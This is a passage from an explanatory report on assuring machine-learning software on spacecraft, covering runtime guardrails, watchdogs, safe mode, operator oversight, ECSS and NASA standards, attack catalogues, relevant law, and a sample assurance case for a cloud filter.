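These runs tested the guardrails without any controller, learned or otherwise. In single simulations, Dunlap and colleagues added a conventional controller designed to break the constraints, and both kinds of filter prevented it from doing so. By the formula used earlier for hardware tests, 2,000 runs without a failure put the upper bound on the central filter's failure rate at 0.15%, but only for situations like the simulated ones. The simulation gave the central filter every spacecraft's position and commands. In orbit, it would need reliable radio links to get them, and a fault in the filter could affect all five spacecraft.

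The filter couldn't enforce a limit on fuel, because enforcing the other constraints uses fuel. Instead, the researchers used a switch to a backup controller, which takes over before a spacecraft reaches its fuel limit and steers it into an orbit around the target where it can coast indefinitely. The spacecraft keeps a safe distance there, but may break some of the other constraints.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of learned controllers. In a laboratory where drones imitate the motion of satellites, a neural network with a guardrail stayed on task and within its constraints despite real disturbances. Most versions of the guardrail took well under 2 milliseconds per check on commercial and radiation-tolerant processors, which is fast enough to check ten commands a second.

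The STARS team also found that a network can come to depend on its guardrail. If engineers train the network with the guardrail on and don't penalise it for triggering interventions, it may rely on the guardrail in risky situations instead of learning to act safely. Switching off the guardrail would then be more dangerous than if the network had trained without one. Engineers should test the network with and without its guardrail, and count how often the guardrail intervenes.

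### The CubeSat's watchdog

Unlike a guardrail, which checks whether a command is safe, a watchdog predicts whether the controller is about to perform badly. The watchdog for AFRL's Sun-avoiding CubeSat was BetterNet, a statistical model that engineers fitted to simulations. It uses the values in the network's inner layers to estimate the chance that the satellite will meet both its pointing and Sun-avoidance requirements. It also scores how unusual the situation is compared with those simulations.

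In the flight data, predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, giving nearly six minutes of warning before the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds. The score for unusual situations stayed low, which suggests the simulations had covered this kind of case.

But the network was turning the sensor away from the Sun, as it should. Once the Sun is less than 15° from the target (the 45° Sun limit minus the 30° pointing limit), no orientation can meet both requirements. Operators can calculate the Sun's path well in advance, so a simple geometric forecast might have given the same warning sooner. Hobbs and colleagues don't compare the watchdog with one. The flight also didn't test whether a watchdog could predict failures that nobody can calculate, which would make it more useful.

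One event also can't establish how often the watchdog misses a problem. A watchdog that misses half of all problems would have an even chance of catching a single one. To measure false alarms, the team would need a fixed alarm threshold and long periods in which the controller performed well. The paper gives no threshold, and 900 seconds is when a curve began to fall. If operators set the threshold low enough to ignore small dips, they would get less than six minutes of warning.

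Hobbs and colleagues leave the guardrails' performance to a later paper. AFRL confirms that both safeguards flew in shadow mode, so their records can show when a guardrail would have intervened, but not how well it would have worked.

According to Hobbs and colleagues, if a network only chooses where the spacecraft points, as the CubeSat's does, its guardrails can only switch controllers or change the goal given to the controller. They tend to intervene unnecessarily and can't directly limit speed or turning force. A filter like the one in the docking example needs access to the lower-level commands, which may belong to another company's software.

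### Wrong data and wrong models

A guardrail calculates its margin from the same kind of measurements that the controller uses. If the spacecraft in the docking example is 12 metres from the port but its navigation system reports 15, the guardrail calculates a margin of 2.5 metres when there is none. DART's collision avoidance failed in 2005 because it relied on wrong navigation data.

Engineers can add a monitor that stops the guardrail from acting on old or implausible data. Auto GCAS, for example, doesn't act if a system it relies on has failed, because with wrong data about the jet's orientation it might pull the jet into the ground. But this leaves the vehicle without a guardrail while the fault lasts, so an independent sensor is better protection.

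The guardrail's model of the vehicle can be wrong too. If the thrusters give only half the expected braking, the spacecraft needs 25 metres to stop instead of 12.5. If they respond five seconds late, it needs 15 metres. Hobbs and colleagues warn in their tutorial that the safety guarantee no longer holds when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model.

Designers can allow for a range of errors. *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* (Breeden and Panagou, 2021) presents a controller that stays safe and completes the docking under any disturbance up to a set size. Because the controller must always assume the worst disturbance, it rules out some paths that would usually be safe. In the docking example, allowing for brakes that are 20% too weak means braking from 15.6 metres on every approach. A disturbance larger than the designers allowed for can still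 cause a collision.

### Missing and conflicting rules

A guardrail enforces only constraints written in a form it can check. Limits on distance, speed and battery charge are easy to express as numbers. "Don't approach the wrong satellite" is harder because it depends on recognising the satellite, and a second model used for that could also be wrong. The same is true of "don't discard a picture of a flood". For image filters, a protected random sample of the rejected pictures is a better safeguard.

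Separate guardrails can also issue conflicting commands. The tutorial describes an aircraft system that deals with the most urgent danger first, so it may avoid the ground by flying into a no-fly zone. A single guardrail for all dangers could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

Meinert, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations*, propose a compromise for a spacecraft that has to catch a tumbling satellite with a robotic arm. They use separate filters for the spacecraft's position, orientation and arm, and each filter accounts for the safe commands from the earlier ones. They based the constraints on ESA's guidelines for close approaches. The filters kept the spacecraft safe at various tumbling rates, but only in simulation.

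Sometimes no command satisfies every constraint, so one has to be relaxed. It is best to decide which one before the flight. The STARS programme's prototype interface lets operators rank the constraints, set their limits and switch them off.

A guardrail that intervenes too readily also causes problems. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, because pilots would not have accepted the system otherwise. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. On a spacecraft, a needless intervention may waste fuel or abort a docking that was going well, and operators may likewise switch the guardrail off.

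### When safe mode is no help

Most spacecraft already have a basic form of runtime assurance called safe mode. After a fault, the spacecraft turns its solar panels towards the Sun, tries to contact the ground and waits for instructions. This works well in an empty orbit, where a satellite can usually wait for hours or days without hitting anything.

During a close approach, waiting can cause an accident. If the spacecraft in the docking example enters safe mode 15 metres from the port and stops using its thrusters, it will hit the port 30 seconds later at 0.5 m/s. A lander has even less time. If its engine shuts down while it is hovering 100 metres above the Moon, it will hit the ground about 11 seconds later at 18 m/s.

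These phases need their own fallbacks. A spacecraft near another satellite can back away or move to a safe orbit around it. Dunlap and colleagues also require their simulated spacecraft to stay on paths that would miss the target for the next 500 seconds if the thrusters failed. This is impossible in the last metres of a docking, when the spacecraft has to head for the port, so it must approach slowly enough that a failure would do little damage. Dunlap and colleagues lower the speed limit as the spacecraft gets closer, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s at the target.

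A lander's only option may be to finish the landing with a simpler controller. That controller needs as much testing as the one it replaces, including tests in which it takes over halfway down. If a repair craft's arm is already holding another satellite, firing the thrusters for a sudden retreat could damage both, so the guardrail has to check for such conditions before it acts.

### What operators can correct

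Operators have very little time to stop a bad approach. A spacecraft 15 metres away and closing at 0.5 m/s must start braking within five seconds. Near the Moon, a radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds each way, which leaves the operator 2.4 seconds to notice the problem and react. At Mars, the round trip takes at least six minutes, during which the spacecraft would travel 180 metres.

The delay is negligible in low orbit, but the satellite is often out of contact. If it has ten minutes of contact in every 95-minute orbit and a warning comes six minutes before a failure, like the watchdog's, there is only about a one in six chance of any contact during those six minutes. More ground stations or relay satellites would raise that chance.

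Operators can do more before a manoeuvre than during it. Beforehand, they can choose the controller, set the guardrail's limits and make the spacecraft wait at a safe distance until they approve the next step. They can also correct slow problems, such as a battery that charges a little less each week or a classifier that is losing accuracy. In the STARS concept, a human supervises the satellite and can override the network with scripted commands. The prototype interface includes a timeline that shows when and why the guardrail intervened, but Hobbs and colleagues had not yet tested how well operators work with the interface.

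Letting operators switch constraints off has risks as well. The option helped pilots trust Auto GCAS, and an operator may have good reason to use it, for example when a broken sensor keeps triggering a constraint. But if contact ends before the operator switches the constraint back on, the satellite flies without it until the next pass. A time limit on how long a constraint can stay off would reduce this risk.

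### Learning in orbit

Operators would have even less control over a network that keeps learning in orbit. In their CubeSat paper, Hobbs and colleagues expect engineers to move from fixed weights to regular updates from the ground, and perhaps later to onboard training. Engineers could then test very little before a new version took control, so safety would depend heavily on watchdogs and guardrails. According to the paper, nobody has yet established concrete steps for verifying such a system.

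A guardrail is fairly well suited to this role. The stopping distance in the docking example depends on the thrusters, not the network's weights, so the check stays valid however much the network changes. A guardrail can also keep the spacecraft safe while the network tries new actions. But a network that learns this way may come to depend on the guardrail, as the STARS networks did.

A watchdog like BetterNet would have more trouble, because its predictions rely on the internal values of one particular network. When training changes the network's weights, the same values may no longer mean the same thing. Engineers would then have to refit the watchdog using simulations of the new network, and a satellite may lack the computing power to do this on board. Until the watchdog was refitted, nobody could be sure its predictions were reliable.

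Guardrails also don't stop a network from performing worse while staying within its safety limits. A controller that gradually learned to point a camera 5° off target might never break a safety constraint. The satellite could catch this by running each new version in shadow mode first, but it would need a measure of success that the learning process can't change, such as the positions of known stars in the camera's pictures.

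## What proof do standards and regulators ask for?

Standards and regulators call for plenty of proof about a spacecraft's software, but little of it is specific to trained models. Europe's space standards body has published detailed advice on machine learning, but projects only have to follow it if a contract requires it. The laws that apply to satellites mostly cover what a satellite does, such as which frequencies it uses, rather than how its software makes decisions.

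### How engineers normally accept space software

Engineers first work out the worst harm a piece of software could cause, which determines how much evidence they have to produce. In Europe, the categories come from the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), through which ESA, national agencies and industry associations develop common standards. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) applies the same categories to trained models:

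| Worst consequence | Category with no other safeguard | Category with another safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of life or of the whole system | A | B |
| Loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
| Minor effects | D | – |

The other safeguard can be hardware, a second program or a procedure for operators. If it is a program, it must meet the higher category itself, so a guardrail that lets a docking network drop from category A to B has to meet category A. A cloud filter would probably be in category C, because it could discard much of the mission's data. It might drop to D if operators could notice the problem and switch the filter off in time.

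Engineers then trace each requirement to code and tests. For example, they would link the earlier requirement that a heater switch on below 5 °C to the relevant part of the design, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow these links forwards to check that every requirement has code and a test, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement.

### Where a trained model breaks the trace

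Suppose a filter must label a picture "cloudy" when clouds cover more than 70% of it. A reviewer can trace this requirement to a collection of labelled pictures, a training program and a large set of weights, but no further, because no particular weight implements the 70% threshold.

Nobody can trace a given weight back to the requirement it serves, either. ECSS warns that a network first trained for another purpose may keep abilities unrelated to its new task. Tests based on the requirements may never reveal them.

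ECSS acknowledges that its software quality rules suit deterministic control programs rather than systems that learn. It advises projects to follow the existing standards as far as possible and leave out activities that cannot be done on a learned model. This is practical, but it means projects skip the activities that would have explained the program's behaviour, such as inspecting its logic.

Testing alone can't fill this gap for the most dangerous functions. The handbook quotes an aviation target of fewer than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Showing through testing that a system meets this target would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years, by the formula used earlier for hardware tests.

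### ECSS's advice on machine learning

Much of the advice on data borrows an idea from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. Engineers define an operational design domain, meaning the range of conditions in which the model is supposed to work. For a cloud filter, this might include certain heights of the Sun, types of ground and seasons. The engineers then check whether the data cover that range, including the worst cases. This partly restores traceability, because a reviewer can at least follow a requirement to the pictures that represent it.

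ECSS suggests keeping about 10% of a small dataset for the final test, or 1% of one with more than a million examples. It says developers should use this test set only once and never add artificially altered copies to it. They should also keep telemetry in the order it was recorded. The OPS-SAT benchmark does not follow this last recommendation because its telemetry was split at random.

The handbook treats data from real sensors as inherently representative, although it adds that they may not suit the task. That assumption is too strong, because a classifier trained on real Sentinel-2 images did badly on images from Kanyini's camera. Elsewhere, ECSS does list a change of sensor between training and use as a common problem.

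For training, ECSS recommends starting with the simplest model that might work and comparing it, where possible, with a method that doesn't use machine learning. Developers should record every version of the data and software, because training involves chance and can produce a different model each time.

The recommended tests go well beyond an average score:

- Developers should score the most dangerous or difficult cases separately, such as very dark pictures.
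- They should try inputs from outside the design domain, noisy inputs and deliberate attacks.
- They should flip bits in the model's weights to imitate radiation.
- If they compress the model, they should repeat the tests on the compressed version and again on the flight hardware.

ECSS also describes neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs have activated. It has a similar weakness to code coverage, since a neuron can be active in thousands of correct answers and still contribute to a wrong one. Under the handbook, each project decides what score is good enough.

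ECSS recommends a "safety cage", its term for guardrails like those described earlier, to limit the harm from mistakes that testing misses. Its rule for building one is "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." In one example, a network estimates the distance to another satellite from pictures, and a Kalman filter calculates the range that distance should fall in. If the estimate is outside the range, the spacecraft can rely on other sensors or move away. Like other guardrails, this check works best with independent data.

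ECSS also suggests penalising a model during training when it gets close to the cage's limits. The STARS team saw networks come to depend on their guardrail, which supports this suggestion.

After launch, operators should log the model's inputs and outputs, keep older versions, and try each update in shadow mode or on a small share of cases. The ECSS handbook leaves out on-board training because ECSS considers it unlikely in the near future. That view already looks dated, as researchers have trained a cloud detector in flight.

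### Does the handbook bind anyone?

The handbook contains guidelines, not requirements, and excludes category A software. ECSS writes that each project has to define its own standards for AI. A customer such as ESA could still make the guidelines binding by including them in a contract.

A binding standard may follow. ECSS (2025) included ECSS-E-ST-40-02C, a standard on machine learning software, in a chart of its documents, with a mark that probably means the standard is new and still in preparation. In August 2026, ECSS's *Space engineering* still listed the 2024 handbook as active. An ESA project aims to extend the handbook by working through three uses: telemetry, camera navigation and Earth observation.

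ECSS also hopes to reuse an aviation standard for machine learning. Its November 2024 handbook describes that standard as planned for 2023, so aviation doesn't seem to have had a finished standard for ECSS to reuse at the time.

### NASA's rules

NASA's software rules bind its own projects and, through their contracts, its contractors. The 2022 edition of its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D, sorts software into classes by use, with software for crewed spacecraft in the highest. Projects must trace requirements to code and tests in both directions. A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, sets out how assurance staff check the work.

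For safety-critical software, NASA requires 100% "modified condition/decision coverage". If the code contains a decision such as "if the battery is low and the camera is on", the tests must show that each of the two conditions can change the outcome by itself.

This coverage rule is demanding for conventional code but weak for a neural network. Like simpler measures of code coverage, it would provide almost no evidence about the weights of the University of Würzburg's attitude controller. A NASA project flying such a network therefore needs either other evidence, such as closed-loop tests, or a guardrail written in conventional code, where the coverage rule is meaningful.

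### Catalogues of attacks

The ECSS handbook recommends testing models against attacks but leaves out the details. ESA funded a separate project, "Assurance for Space Domain AI Applications", in which the Polish company KP Labs and Warsaw University of Technology worked on making AI for space more secure and easier to explain. Kotowski and colleagues write that the team worked with ESA's operations engineers to identify the main threats, and that the poisoning of telemetry models was one of them. That work led to the Trojan Horse Hunt.

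The project also produced the *Catalogue of Security Risks for AI Applications in Space*, which gives examples of risks such as data poisoning and hidden triggers, along with possible countermeasures. A free illustrated summary, published in January 2025, describes nine common risks and links them to existing security guidance. Only registered users from ESA's member states can open the full catalogue, so a supplier elsewhere can't easily check its model against it.

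The Aerospace Corporation's public SPARTA matrix lists ways to attack spacecraft, including poisoning AI training data, along with countermeasures. In 2024, Thummala and colleagues criticized SPARTA for overlooking physical changes to whatever a spacecraft photographs, such as a pattern painted on a satellite or a field. The entry on poisoning doesn't cover these attacks, because they leave the training data unchanged. The Aerospace Corporation updates the matrix, so engineers should check whether the latest version includes them.

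Both catalogues help engineers decide what to test. Neither can settle how much evidence is enough.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act probably has little effect on most onboard models. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which it defines largely by use, such as recruitment, border control and the safety of critical infrastructure, and spacecraft are not a separate category. A model that filters out cloudy images would therefore probably avoid these duties, but one that keeps a communications network running safely might have to meet them. A model isn't exempt just because it runs in orbit, and the Act can cover a foreign company's system if people in the EU use its output.

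AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes is exempt, whoever builds it, but a system that serves both an army and farmers would not be.

The European Commission proposed the EU Space Act in June 2025. It would set rules on collision avoidance, cybersecurity and environmental impact, but would exempt spacecraft used only for defence or national security. Operators would presumably have to consider attacks on an onboard model when they assess their cybersecurity risks, which is a much narrower task than showing that the model gives correct answers. More specific rules may come through technical standards. *Welcome Words* (Domenjoud, 2026) opened a March 2026 workshop in Luxembourg on the role of these standards under the Act.

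In the United States, three agencies license commercial missions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers launch and re-entry, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) radio use and debris-mitigation plans, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) private Earth imaging. None of these licences certifies that an onboard model is accurate. The FAA examines computing systems that affect public safety during launch and re-entry, so a model that steered a rocket would face closer scrutiny than one that turned a satellite in orbit. The US military doesn't need an FCC or NOAA licence for its own satellites and applies internal rules instead.

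The satellite maker Thales Alenia Space (2025) complained that emerging AI standards "remain fragmented". A company with several customers may have to assemble different evidence for each.

### A sample assurance case for a cloud filter

Where no rule specifies how much evidence is enough, an operator can write an assurance case. Engineers often draw one as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it, and the evidence at the bottom. Farrell and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle whose developers used such a tree to break down the task of following a pipe without hitting obstacles.

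For a hypothetical satellite, the main claim could be: "With this camera and this version of the filter, we will lose no more than 1.2% of all scenes because the filter mistakes them for cloudy ones." The figure is the limit that CloudScout's developers had to meet. The argument is that the main claim holds if all of these smaller ones do:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
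| The test pictures resemble what the camera will record | Labelled pictures covering the whole design domain | Before launch, the camera has taken no pictures from orbit |
| The filter stays within the limit on those pictures | One final test, with separate scores for ice, desert and sea | Some types of ground may have few pictures |
| The filter that runs in orbit is the one engineers tested | Tests on flight hardware, a signed file and regular checks with known pictures | Radiation may flip bits between checks |
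| Operators will notice if the filter gets worse | Random rejected pictures, sent down and labelled | A small sample may miss the problem |
| Operators can stop the damage | A tested command that makes the satellite keep every picture | Pictures already deleted are gone |

Before launch, the weakest part of the argument is the claim that the test pictures resemble the real ones. Φsat-2's marine software was trained on carefully simulated pictures but still misclassified ordinary sea as sediment. The operator can support the claim better by launching with the filter in shadow mode, as Φ-sat-1's team did, and labelling real pictures before allowing the filter to delete any.

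If the satellite takes 1,000 scenes a day and the filter would reject 650 of them, the limit allows 12 clear scenes among those rejects, or 1.8%. If a reviewer checks 161 randomly chosen rejects and finds no clear scene, the 95% upper bound on the share of clear scenes is just below the limit. But a filter that wrongly rejects ten clear scenes a day, which is within the limit, would pass this test only about 8% of the time. To give that filter an 80% chance of passing, the reviewer would need to check about 11,000 rejects, or 17 days' worth, in a test that allows some errors.

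Labelling 11,000 scenes at ten seconds each would take about 31 hours. Sending them to the ground is harder, because the filter is meant to save downlink. ECSS suggests sending reduced copies when developers need data for retraining, and thumbnails would often be enough here too, because they show large clouds. Even 11,000 scenes may be too few, because neighbouring scenes tend to look alike. The operator should also repeat the test later, because 17 days cover only one season.

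Once the filter is allowed to delete pictures, the weakest part of the case is the claim that operators will notice if the filter gets worse. They may stop checking samples of the rejected pictures after a few good months, and the case would then rest on old evidence. Operators can guard against this by making the permission expire. For example, the satellite could go back to keeping every picture if nobody has checked a new sample for a month.
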